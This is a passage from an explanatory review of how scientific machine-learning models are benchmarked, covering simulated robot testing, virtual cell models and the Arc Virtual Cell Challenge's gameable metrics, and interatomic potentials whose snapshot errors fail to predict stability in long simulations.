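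Other researchers build their simulations from real places. *PolaRiS* (2025) turns scans of real rooms into simulated ones and measures agreement between simulated and real success rates partly with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It equals 1 when the two sets of rates lie on a rising straight line, which can happen even if every simulated rate is half the real one. *PolaRiS* also uses a measure of ranking errors that gives a mistake more weight when the real difference between two models is large. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) applies similar methods to ropes and soft toys. For one model that packed toys, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had declined by 7,000, so the developers could have used the simulation to decide when to stop training. For some other models, the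 simulation reproduced the trend but not the actual success rates.

There is less evidence for simulations that software builds automatically. Jangir and colleagues turned videos of robots into simulated scenes and had members of the public compare six models in 8,749 pairs of clips. They checked the results against a real robot with only three models on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and on the real robot. All the models they compared did much better in four scenes that other researchers had built by hand than in 70 automatically built scenes based on the same collection of videos, which suggests that testing in only a few scenes can overstate a model's ability.

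Simulators are also poor at modeling fine contact between objects, such as a charger being pushed into a socket. Some of the failures in Erlangen involved such contact. The hook on an Ethernet cable caught on the instruction manual, and the robot could not push the cable down into the box.

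## Virtual cell models: building a benchmark and finding its flaws

A virtual cell model predicts how a living cell will respond to an intervention such as a drug or a genetic change. Checking its prediction takes a laboratory experiment, whereas anyone can see whether a robot folded a towel. The experiment produces thousands of numbers, and biologists disagree about how to compare them with the prediction.

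In the most common task, a model predicts the effects of turning down a single gene. Human cells have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, so biologists measure its activity by counting the copies. They can turn a gene down with a technique called CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi. This is called a knockdown, and other genes become more or less active in response. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists knock down many genes in one large batch of cells and count the RNA in each cell separately. The model receives measurements from untreated cells, known as controls, and the name of a gene, and predicts how active every gene will be after the knockdown.

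Even the largest experiments cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of gene and cell type. A drug company with a reliable model could simulate thousands of knockdowns and test only the most promising ones in the laboratory.

### Early claims and simple averages

The claims made for GEARS, a deep learning model from 2023, are typical of the early ones. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that the model outperformed the alternatives on two Perturb-seq datasets, with 1,092 and 1,543 knockdowns. For single genes, the alternatives were an older deep learning model called CPA and two baselines, one that predicts no change and one that passes the effect along an estimated network of genes. This comparison left out the average response to all the knockdowns in the training data, a baseline that turned out to be much harder to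 beat.

Developers then trained larger models, including scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation, on tens of millions of cells and said they could be used to predict the effects of knockdowns, among other things. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five such foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines. None of the seven models beat the baselines at predicting the effects of changing one gene or two genes at once.

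Other groups found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, beat the best deep learning models with a simple baseline of their own. In *Systema*, Viñas Torné and colleagues tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that averaging all the cells that had undergone any knockdown worked about as well as the three models.

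Predicting the average response for every gene can score well because many knockdowns have a similar effect, such as slowing the cell's growth. Suppose each response is the sum of a shared part and a gene-specific part that is uncorrelated with it. The correlation between the shared part and the whole response is then the square root of the fraction of the variance that the shared part explains. If that fraction is 81%, a baseline that predicts only the shared part, and so makes the same prediction for every gene, has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured responses.

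This also gave defenders of deep learning an argument, because when such a baseline scores 0.9 on a metric, a better model can't score much higher. Miller and colleagues make this argument in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributing the negative findings largely to the metrics rather than the models.

Average error has a similar problem, because most genes barely respond to a given knockdown. Suppose a knockdown shifts 30 of 18,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise adds 0.05 to the squared error of every gene. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.05 + 30/18,000, or 0.0517. A perfect prediction gives 0.05, which is only 3% lower. A model that exactly predicts the shifts in all 30 genes, the ones a biologist would want to know about, but is off by 0.05 units on each of the others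 has an error of 0.0525, which is worse than predicting no change.

Training a model to minimise this kind of error has a cost too. The safest strategy is to make nearly the same cautious prediction for every knockdown, a failure that *Diversity by Design* (2025) calls mode collapse. The researchers behind that study gave more weight to the genes that matter biologically, and the models they trained this way performed better. They also calibrated their metrics with a negative baseline, which contains no information about the particular knockdown, and a positive baseline, which is close to the best result possible. In its simplest form, the calculation is

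calibrated score = (model − negative) / (positive − negative)

If predicting the average response gives a correlation of 0.60, repeating the experiment gives 0.70 and a model gives 0.65, the model has achieved half of the possible improvement. When the two baselines score about the same, the metric can't separate good predictions from bad ones. The critics took this proposal seriously. Workshop slides from EMBL (2025), the European laboratory where Huber works, list it as one of two alternatives to the usual scoring. The other is Viñas Torné and colleagues' method, which compares each response with the average response instead of with untreated cells.

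If deep learning models had looked weak because the metrics were poor, they should do well in tests of whether they find the right genes. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on nine models: six specialised predictors and three simpler reference models. It used nine datasets from seven studies and scored each model on several metrics. One metric was the overlap between the 50 genes a model predicted would change most and the 50 that changed most in the experiment.

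The results support the complaint about metrics. On cells from people whose data the models had not seen, all nine models had correlations above 0.9 with the measured responses, yet the overlap in the top 50 genes was only about 0.35. When Mao and colleagues held out genes unlike those in the training data instead of random ones, the average squared error fell by about 10%, which looks like an improvement, but the overlap fell by 23%. With drugs, CPA predicted the right direction of change for about 81% of the affected genes, but its predicted changes were less than 30% of the measured size. A simple additive model got the overall size about right, but its directions were correct only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

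VCBench gives less support to the claim that deep learning models win once the metric is fair. For unfamiliar cancer cell lines, the predictor PRNet was best at finding the affected genes, and another predictor, BioLORD, was best at predicting the level of activity. When the team combined both measures and added the tests on new donors, the additive model came third, ahead of four of the six predictors. When two genes changed at once, no model's overlap reached 0.20, even if both genes had appeared separately in the training data.

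VCBench can't settle the dispute because it doesn't use the exact metrics that Miller and colleagues proposed. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* also describes the question as open, and recommends choosing metrics according to the intended use. Still, a claim that a virtual cell model works should now come with at least two comparisons, one with the average response and one with a repeat of the experiment.

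### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

During this argument, the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Palo Alto, was building a shared test. It opened the first Virtual Cell Challenge on June 26, 2025, with a top prize of $100,000. In its launch announcement, the Arc Institute (2025) said researchers had struggled to compare models because evaluation methods were inconsistent and data quality varied. The organisers hoped to repeat the success of CASP, a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins, which they credited with making the AlphaFold model possible.

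Arc wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a Perturb-seq experiment. To get reference answers, it ran a new experiment, knocking down 300 genes and measuring about 300,000 cells, or roughly 1,000 per gene. The genes' effects ranged from dramatic to subtle, so a model couldn't do well by getting only the obvious cases right. Arc used CRISPRi for the knockdowns partly because the measurements show directly how far the target gene has been turned down.

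The cells came from H1, a line of human embryonic stem cells. Most public data came from other lines, such as the leukaemia line K562. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains that this would put a model that had only memorised how K562 cells respond at a disadvantage. Arc thought predicting responses in a completely new type of cell was too difficult for a first competition, so it gave the teams some H1 responses to learn from.

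It divided the 300 knockdowns into three groups. Teams could train on 150 and use another 50 to compare their progress on a public leaderboard. The responses to the last 100 stayed hidden for the final ranking, and teams were to learn only a week before the deadline which genes these were.

The dataset was effectively smaller than 300,000 cells might suggest. Turbine, a biotechnology company and competitor, points out in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that cells with the same knockdown are so alike that they amount to about one data point. By that count, the dataset had 150 examples for training and 100 for the final test.

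Arc scored each submission on three metrics. The mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far the predicted activity is from the measured activity, averaged over all G genes:

MAE = (1/G) × Σ |predicted − measured|

The differential expression score measures whether a model correctly identifies which genes become more or less active than in the controls, which is often what biologists care about most. The perturbation discrimination score measures whether a model's predictions distinguish one knockdown from another. For each knockdown, the scoring software calculates the distance from the predicted response to every measured response and counts how many responses to other knockdowns are closer than the right one. A prediction gets full marks if the right response is the closest. The software uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all genes.

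Arc then expressed each result relative to a baseline that predicts the average of the training data (Kasianov, 2025, *Arc Institute Opens Virtual Cell Challenge With $175K in AI Benchmarking Prizes*). In theory, the three metrics complemented one another, since two test for biologically interesting patterns and MAE should catch predictions with unrealistic values.

### How teams raised their scores

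More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and almost all their models did worse than the baseline on MAE. Arc was not entirely surprised, because so much of the variation in individual genes is noise. Any submission that did worse than the baseline got zero for that metric, however large its error. If the baseline's error is 0.10, a model with an error of 0.11 and one with an error of 50 both get zero. A team that had given up on beating the baseline could therefore make its predictions as unrealistic as it liked without lowering its MAE score.

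Participants soon noticed this. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, the participant gmdbioinformatics (2025) describes how teams multiplied their scores by increasing the variance of their predictions or converting them to logarithms. Random data treated this way sometimes scored higher than the best models. In *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, the participant claudiachu99 explains that some teams submitted raw counts for the control cells and logarithms for the cells with a knockdown. A count of 100 becomes about 4.6 on the logarithmic scale, so an active gene's activity would seem to have collapsed even if it had not changed, and the software would list the gene as affected.

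The discrimination score had a different weakness, which a cell with only two genes can illustrate. Suppose the first knockdown raises the activity of both genes by 4 units, a true effect of (4, 4), and the second has a true effect of (1, 0). A model predicts (1, 1) for the first knockdown. The prediction correctly shows both genes rising equally, but the effect is too small. Its distance to the right answer is 3 + 3 = 6, and its distance to the wrong one is 0 + 1 = 1, so the software counts the wrong answer as closer.

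If the team multiplies the prediction by ten, it becomes (10, 10). Its distance to the right answer is now 6 + 6 = 12, and its distance to the wrong one is 9 + 10 = 19. The right answer is now closer than the wrong one, so the score rises, even though multiplying added no information about the cell and the prediction is now twice as far from the truth.

The reason is that once a prediction is large enough, its exact size no longer affects the ranking. If p is the predicted change in a gene, t is the true change and k is a large multiplier, the distance for that gene is

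|kp − t| = k|p| − sign(p) × t

The first term, added up over all genes, is the same for every candidate answer, so the ranking depends only on the second. The second term adds the true change for each gene the model predicted would rise and subtracts it for each gene the model predicted would fall. In the example, the first term is 20, and the second is 8 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, which gives the distances of 12 and 19. The metric therefore uses only the direction of each predicted change, although it was supposed to take account of the size too.

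Inflation can also backfire. A nearly perfect prediction of (0.9, 0.1) for the second knockdown is much closer to the right answer, (1, 0), than to the wrong one. Multiplied by ten, it becomes (9, 1), which is 9 units from the right answer and 8 from the wrong one. But in the competition, scores generally rose as predictions grew larger. The third-placed team, Outlier, had published an analysis of the effect and used the Challenge's training data to choose how much to scale its predictions.

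Enlarging predictions wasn't necessarily cheating. Models that minimise average error tend to predict effects that are too small, as CPA did in VCBench, so some enlargement corrects a real fault. In the example, multiplying by four would have given exactly the right answer. But multiplying by more didn't lower the discrimination score, and the MAE score, which should have penalised it, was already at zero and couldn't fall further. Arc Institute says the scaling effect is not a bug as such, and that teams still had to capture real biological signals to reach the top.

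Competitors clearly optimised for a metric at the expense of its purpose, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Xi Peng of Sichuan University openly designed the second-placed entry around the scoring, having worked out that the discrimination score carried about twice the weight of the differential expression score. The winners, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene responded to knockdowns in the training data. They reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines on the other two metrics.

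Arc thought it would be unfair to change the rules drastically in the middle of the competition. Instead, it added a second prize of $100,000, the Generalist Prize, and judged it on seven metrics. These were the original three plus four that it had used to evaluate State, its own virtual cell model:

| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | predicted and measured activity of every gene |
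| Differential expression score | predicted and measured lists of affected genes |
| Perturbation discrimination score | each prediction with all the measured responses |
| Pearson delta correlation | predicted and measured changes from the controls |
| Spearman correlation of fold changes | the order of genes by size of change |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | affected genes found against false alarms |
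| Spearman correlation of effect sizes | the order of knockdowns by strength of effect |

Arc ranked entries on each metric and awarded the prize for the best average rank. This made tricks less effective, because an inflated prediction that gains places on discrimination now loses them on MAE. A team from Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won. However, Arc considered only the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics, so a cautious model with realistic numbers could have been excluded before anyone looked at its other qualities.

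Turbine's entry came 15th in the main ranking. It was a regression, a simple statistical method that in this form dates from 1970, and Turbine had not trained it beforehand on a large collection of cells. Most of its predictive power came from a few other Perturb-seq datasets, which took weeks to clean and align. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) places the entry third in the broader evaluation. The company also found that Arc's way of calculating the precision-recall metric gave unexpectedly high scores to models like its own, which predict one average response per knockdown instead of individual cells.

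A small model took 14th place, just above it. One of its makers, pablormier, says in *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* that they could train it in minutes. There were more than 300 final submissions, so these results are hard to dismiss as luck. They show that a high place in the 2025 ranking was weak evidence of a sophisticated understanding of cells. They don't show that large models are useless, since the overall winner and the generalist winner both used extensive prior training.

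### The 2026 repair

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes the second competition, which changed both the task and the scoring. Arc ran Perturb-seq on six cell lines from different tissues and used three for the public leaderboard and three for the final test. It released no training set. For each line, teams received only measurements from control cells and a list of genes, but they could train on any other data, including their own.

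This is closer to what biologists need. Some cells are rare, don't multiply outside the body or can't survive in a dish while diseased, so researchers want to predict their responses from experiments on other cells. The change also removed the 150 training examples that teams had used in 2025 to tune their models to the H1 line.

The final ranking combined six metrics. Arc had concluded that no single metric captures a model's quality, and that a narrow scoring rule encourages teams to optimise for the score instead of the biology. Teams can still do this with a wider set of metrics, but they have to find a change that raises some scores more than it lowers the others.

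A laboratory at Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263. Seventh place was only 0.0198 behind second. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reported the results in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), and according to its title, the top seven all looked to real experiments for answers.

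The leading teams whose methods are known started with measured responses from other cells and adapted them to the new ones. They could do this because "unseen" applied to the cell lines, not the genes. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 already appeared in a public K562 dataset, and 298 appeared in data from two other lines. A team could look up the effect of knocking down the same gene in other cells, then estimate how the new cells would differ.

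The teams' resources varied widely. Illumina drew on its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines, and used statistical methods to weight the most relevant experiments more heavily. FlowState had no laboratory and no pretrained foundation model. It assembled 222 public datasets from 128 studies and spent much of its effort making them comparable. Xaira had trained a foundation model, X-Cell, on more than 37 million cells, but combined the model's output with measured responses and corrected it statistically.

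Small technical choices could change the order below first place. Teams had to submit generated individual cells as well as an average response, and the same average can arise in different ways. If a gene's average activity falls by 10%, every cell may have changed slightly, or a few cells may have changed a lot. Arc found that changing how the individual cells were generated, while keeping the average response fixed, could move the score by 0.004, and third and fourth place were only about 0.002 apart.

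The public leaderboard was an imperfect guide too. Across 638 teams, scores on the first three cell lines correlated strongly with scores on the final three, but the order changed more among the top 20. FlowState rose from fifth to second, and Xaira's team fell from second to third. The test evidently separates strong entries from weak ones but doesn't reliably rank the strong ones.

### What a win proves

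Illumina's lead of 0.1051 is more than five times the gap between second and seventh place, so a choice about how to generate cells is unlikely to explain it. The result is good evidence that Illumina made the best predictions for these three cell lines on these six metrics, but weaker evidence about cells in general, because three lines are a small sample no matter how many genes Arc tested in each. The models also did much worse on U-87MG, a brain tumour line in which a typical knockdown affected 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines.

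The ranking also can't show how much of Illumina's lead came from its method and how much from its data. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas for the win in the headline of its announcement, and a member of the team credited the depth, diversity and quality of the data. But private data can't fully explain the ranking, since Xaira also had plenty and finished behind two people who used public datasets. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to run Illumina's method on public data alone or give the atlas to a rival team. It would also help to know how closely the cell lines in the atlas resemble those in the test, because in VCBench, models found fewer of the affected genes when the cells were less like those in the training data.

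A score of 0.4399 is also hard to interpret on its own. A biologist who wants to know how a gene behaves in a new cell line can already look up its effect in K562, so the useful comparison is between the winning prediction and a copy of that measurement. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award ceremony that current models don't yet add much information to a direct measurement from another cell line.

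Arc's analysis of the ten leading models on the public leaderboard supports the same conclusion. Knocking down the same gene in two different cell lines produced measured responses with a similarity of 0.55, but the models' predictions for the two lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each line different, which the new task was meant to test.

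The models also predicted too many effects. DeepTech深科技 reports that a typical knockdown in the leaderboard data significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included all 44, more than nine out of ten would be false alarms. A laboratory that followed up every predicted gene would waste most of its effort, so even the model with the best overall score may still be too inaccurate for choosing which genes to study.

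CellGemma, a Google DeepMind language model announced shortly afterwards, targets the differences between cells by learning how each response departs from the average. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, compared it with eight competing methods in 32 tests on held-out data and measured how much of the achievable signal each recovered. CellGemma recovered 49%, predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best published model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

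The developers reported these scores themselves, but the scores include the average-response baseline missing from the early GEARS tests. They also support the critics of earlier models, since CellGemma was the only broad model in the comparison to beat that baseline.

Yet even an accurate prediction of gene activity is a stand-in for what drug developers want to know, such as whether a tumour cell will die. Turbine therefore recommends testing virtual cells on the outcome that matters for each application. Wang and colleagues did so for CAR T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses modified immune cells to attack tumour cells carrying a particular protein. Some thyroid tumours carry too little of the target protein, GPNMB, so the team used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds for ones that might increase it, then tested candidates in the laboratory.

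Some of the compounds raised GPNMB levels on the tumour cells and helped the CAR T cells kill them, although the effect varied between cell lines. A model could not have got this result by exploiting a scoring rule. To judge how much CellGemma contributed, a drug company would also want to know what share of the suggested compounds worked, and how many compounds chosen by an experienced biologist without the model would have worked.

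## Interatomic potentials: accurate on single snapshots, unstable in long simulations

Developers of machine-learned interatomic potentials can compute their reference answers, whereas biologists have to run an experiment to check a virtual cell model. The developers therefore have plenty of test cases and a standard metric. The metric scores a model on one arrangement of atoms at a time, but chemists use these models in simulations of a million steps or more.

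An interatomic potential takes the types and positions of a group of atoms and gives their potential energy, E. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of that energy. If x is the atom's position,

F = −dE/dx

In a molecular dynamics simulation, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each one a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeats the process from the new positions. A step usually covers about one femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. Researchers can use a long enough run to work out a crystal's density, a metal's melting point or how fast lithium ions move through a battery material.

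Chemists usually get accurate forces from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating how electrons behave, but it is slow. Usman, Suleymanova and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Dynamical Stability in Inorganic Semiconductor Nanocrystals*, timed it on a 149-atom cluster of cadmium, selenium and chlorine. Each step took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so simulating a nanosecond would take 231 days. Machine-learned potentials learn to imitate DFT from examples. The five that the team tested took 6 to 66 milliseconds per step on one processor of the same kind, or 2 to 18 hours per nanosecond.

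Developers usually test a model on held-out snapshots, which are single arrangements of atoms with energies and forces from DFT. They report the mean absolute error of the model's energies and forces, with force errors in meV/Å. A millielectronvolt (meV) is a thousandth of an electronvolt (eV), and an ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the length of a short chemical bond.

Held-out snapshots often come from the same simulations as the training snapshots, so their atomic arrangements resemble the training data. In a long simulation, each step starts from positions that the model's own forces produced. A small error can push the atoms into an arrangement slightly unlike the training data, where the next error may be larger. Eventually the atoms may reach arrangements unlike any in the data, where the error on held-out snapshots doesn't measure how the model behaves.

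*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early statement of the problem. The team used a range of models to simulate small molecules, water, a peptide and a solid battery electrolyte, with each run lasting between 150,000 and 2.5 million steps. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured only force errors, or run only a few hundred steps in which the atoms settle into a resting position. On water, ranking the models by force error gave a different order from ranking them by stability or by how well they reproduced the liquid's structure. Some models that were accurate on snapshots produced such extreme forces during a run that the simulation collapsed.

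### One bad snapshot in a million

An average can hide a fatal error. Suppose a model is perfect except for one group of atomic arrangements, which makes up one in a million test snapshots. For that group, it predicts an energy 1 eV too low. This adds a millionth of an eV to the average error, too little to notice when developers report errors in thousandths of an eV. A test set of 10,000 snapshots, the size Fu and colleagues used for small molecules, would have only a 1% chance of containing any of these arrangements.

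The effect on a simulation is much larger. At a constant temperature T, the probability of an arrangement with energy E is proportional to

exp(−E / kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 0.0259 eV. Lowering the energy by 1 eV therefore multiplies the statistical weight by exp(1/0.0259), or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Arrangements that should take up a millionth of the simulated time now outweigh all the others by 60 billion to one.

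A run may take a while to reach this false state, but then it stays there. Atoms in a solid vibrate roughly 10¹³ times a second. If every vibration is an attempt to escape and one in 6 × 10¹⁶ succeeds, the average wait is about 6,000 seconds of simulated time, which is six trillion times longer than a nanosecond run. An energy that was 1 eV too high would add just as much to the average error but would usually do far less harm, because it would only make already rare arrangements rarer in the simulation. If those arrangements lie on the route of a chemical reaction, however, the error would slow down or block the reaction.

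In October, Ananth and Yue (2026) proved in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a potential can have a very small average error and still produce an almost completely wrong simulation. They constructed potentials whose average energy and force errors shrink exponentially as the number of atoms grows, while the total variation distance between the model's simulation and the correct one approaches 1. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of atomic arrangements, between the shares of time the two simulations spend in a set. It is 0 if the simulations agree completely and 1 if they never visit the same arrangements.

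In a large system, a modest energy error per atom can make a model strongly favor arrangements that should almost never occur. Suppose the correct probability of some group of arrangements is e⁻²ᴺ for N atoms, and the model's energy for them is too low by 3kT per atom, or 0.08 eV at 300 K. The error multiplies the group's weight by e³ᴺ, making it eᴺ times the weight of everything else. With 10 atoms, the correct probability is two in a billion and this ratio is 22,000. With 100 atoms, the correct probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, so no test set could contain such an arrangement, but the ratio is about 10⁴³.

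Running such a simulation for longer doesn't help, because the model's own equilibrium is wrong. Ananth and Yue describe a second failure, kinetic trapping, in which the equilibrium is right but the simulation can't reach it. In this case, the model reproduces every training energy and force exactly, but there is a false basin around each training snapshot. A simulation started from a training snapshot, as simulations often are, would stay in that basin for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

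A trapped simulation can look right if researchers check only one property. In a demonstration with 32 aluminium atoms, a trapped simulation gave the correct heat capacity, although the atoms vibrated at twice the correct frequency and were typically about 1 Å out of place.

The proof concerns worst cases, using faulty potentials that Ananth and Yue designed. They stress that their results don't imply that any particular model fails or show how often such failures happen. Their main theorems also allow potentials without the restrictions that developers usually build in, such as giving the same energy when a molecule is rotated. They extended the result about wrong equilibria to more realistic potentials, but only under extra assumptions. In that version, the error per atom stays the same as the system grows, but the simulated distribution gets worse. This is a reason for caution when chemists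 use a model on larger systems than the ones developers tested it on.

Ananth and Yue also found conditions that rule the problem out. If the total energy error never exceeds δ for any arrangement, the total variation distance is at most 2δ/kT. An error of no more than 1 meV would keep it below 0.08 at 300 K. Nobody can check every arrangement, but the equilibrium will also be correct under a weaker condition, which is that the model is accurate for the arrangements the atoms normally take and never predicts an energy that is much too low for any other.

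They illustrated this with neural networks trained on simplified argon crystals. For crystals of up to 96 atoms, the networks reproduced the size of the atoms' vibrations to within about 1%. At 128 atoms, the force errors were tiny, but the simulated atoms left the crystal arrangement in all four repetitions. Six times as much training data made little difference. When the researchers added an energy barrier around the region that the training data covered, the average squared displacement of the atoms returned to within 2% of the correct value.

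False states also seem to occur in models meant for general use. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that development versions of its potential had false low-energy wells where atoms came very close together. The wells appeared in stress tests far outside the training data. The developers fixed this with two safeguards, one of which replaces the learned energy with a standard formula for the repulsion between nuclei at very short distances. On test snapshots, the model with both safeguards had errors 0.1% larger for energies and 0.6% larger for forces than the model with neither. These differences are no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so the snapshot test gave no reason to choose the safer model.

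### Testing whole simulations

The most direct remedy is to run the simulation and compare the result with a measurement. Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) did this in *UniFFBench* for about 1,500 minerals, using six general-purpose potentials meant to cover most of the periodic table. They simulated each mineral for 50 picoseconds (50,000 steps) at the temperature and pressure of the laboratory measurement. A run counted as a failure if it broke down or finished with a predicted property more than 100% away from the measured value.

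The models ORB and MatterSim completed every run, while CHGNet and M3GNet failed in more than 85% of theirs. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of runs at extreme temperatures and pressures, but about 75% for minerals in which different elements occupy the same crystal sites at random. Energy and force errors at the start of a run were poor predictors of whether it would fail. Mannan and colleagues traced many of the breakdowns in CHGNet and M3GNet to atoms that were close together, where the predicted force changed so abruptly with distance that the simulation would have needed much smaller time steps.

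Completing a run did not guarantee accurate results. The four more stable models generally had average density errors of up to about 10%, while the team considers 2–3% acceptable. These averages exclude failed runs, so they make the models that failed most look better than they should. UMA and MACE-OMAT, two newer models trained on far more data, completed every run but still had density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%.

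ORB completed every run, but its errors on stiffness were above 80% for every elastic constant. An engineer who chose it for its completion rate would have had no warning of these errors. ORB predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, and stiffness depends on how the forces change when the crystal is stretched or sheared.

A stability test can also become too easy to separate good models from bad ones. In *MLIPAudit*, Wehrhan, Walewski and colleagues (2025) simulated eight systems, ranging from small molecules to a protein and two peptides in water, for 100,000 steps (100 picoseconds) at 300 K. The software checked for sudden jumps in temperature and for hydrogen atoms drifting away. Most of the models tested got a perfect score.

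In a separate test of 500,000 steps, MACE-MP, a version of MACE trained on crystals, produced crystalline water at 300 K, a temperature at which water should be liquid. Wehrhan and colleagues had included MACE-MP partly to see whether their tests would reveal the effects of that training. The water test did, but the protein tests mostly didn't, and MACE-MP scored 0.79 out of 1 on them, close to models trained on suitable molecules. Wehrhan and colleagues concluded that the protein runs, which covered 250 picoseconds, were too short to judge how proteins move. Proteins can take far longer to fold or change shape.

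The suite also has a contamination problem, which its makers acknowledge. UMA scored 0.86 on predicting reaction energies, but its training data included the collection that all the test reactions came from. The makers also work for InstaDeep, which trained several of the models compared, though they rank those models separately.

Usman and colleagues simulated their cadmium selenide cluster with DFT for 7.5 picoseconds and took a snapshot every 2.5 femtoseconds. Of the 3,000 snapshots, they used 1,000 to train five models and held out the rest. Atoms barely move in 2.5 femtoseconds, so many of the held-out snapshots were probably close copies of training snapshots. The team then tried to run each model for one nanosecond at 300 K, 133 times as long as the DFT simulation and ten times as long as the MLIPAudit stability test.

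If a model was unstable, they retrained it. They trained ten copies of each model on different parts of the data and looked for moments in a run when the copies disagreed. They calculated the correct forces for a selection of those arrangements with DFT, added them to the training data and tried again. The table gives the force errors before this retraining, for models of the size used in the simulations:

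| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Snapshots added | Outcome of the one-nanosecond test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | 95 | still unstable |
| MACE | 24 | 34 | stable after retraining |
| NequIP | 28 | none | stable from the start |
| PaiNN | 34 | 100 | still unstable |
| SchNet | 89 | several rounds | failed within 40 picoseconds |

Allegro had the smallest force error by a factor of two but never became stable. NequIP was stable without extra data, even though its force error was more than twice as large. Choosing a model by its snapshot error would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for this cluster.

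The study tested one cluster from one starting arrangement at one temperature, so it doesn't show that NequIP is generally more stable than Allegro. A single stable run is also weak evidence about how often a model fails. The instability in the other models varied in severity. SchNet's simulation collapsed, whereas the plots for PaiNN and Allegro show each model's ten copies repeatedly disagreeing by more than a preset limit. The team chose these limits separately for each model, and PaiNN's limit for forces was stricter than the usual minimum. More retraining might have stabilised PaiNN or Allegro.

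### The case for snapshot errors

Developers have good reasons to keep publishing snapshot errors. At NequIP's speed, a test on 2,000 snapshots takes 36 seconds and a one-nanosecond run takes five hours. Mannan and colleagues estimate that making their runs ten times longer would have taken 365,000 processor-days. Snapshot errors are also easy to compare, because two laboratories that use the same snapshots should get the same number, whereas a simulation's outcome depends on the starting arrangement, the step size and how the temperature is controlled.

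A large snapshot error is also a useful warning. In the cadmium selenide study, the two models with the largest force errors both failed. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, a group of 50 researchers (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) consider a test on snapshots necessary but rarely sufficient. They also warn against rejecting a model for a mediocre error, because errors in individual snapshots can average out over a run, and the model may then be good enough for the property a chemist wants.

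Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026), in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, found support for both views. They trained three kinds of models to imitate simple formulas for argon, copper and silicon instead of DFT, so the team knew the exact energy of every arrangement of atoms. For argon and copper, all three had exceptionally low force errors, but their energy curves differed more. One kind, a small neural network, failed to learn that atoms repel each other at short distances, and some of its simulations were unstable. In simulated liquids, however, most of the differences in atomic spacing were small for argon and copper. For copper, the models trained on small clusters matched the correct spacing perfectly.

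Developers and outside groups already use wider sets of tests. In *Crash testing machine learning force fields for molecules, materials, and interfaces*, Poltavsky, Puleva and colleagues (2025) compared simulations from five kinds of models under identical conditions. MLIP Arena, a platform built by Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues, tests whether models obey basic physics and stay stable under extreme conditions, partly because the usual error measures depend on the choice of DFT method.

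ILMlip's developers released the model in November 2026 with results on several such tests. The model completed 119 of 120 runs in MLIP Arena's heating test and predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 K. On Matbench Discovery, which tests how well models identify the stable crystals among about 250,000 hypothetical ones, its largest version scored 0.91, compared with 0.935 for the leading model.

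Hänseroth and Dreßler also reported that ILMlip was much worse than the leading model at predicting how well crystals conduct heat, especially in its smaller versions, and that its predicted densities for molten alkali chlorides were 11–18% too low. The developers reported these scores themselves, but other groups designed several of the tests, so outsiders can repeat them. Readers should check which version produced each result, because the melting points came from a smaller version than the best crystal score.

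### Errors in the reference data

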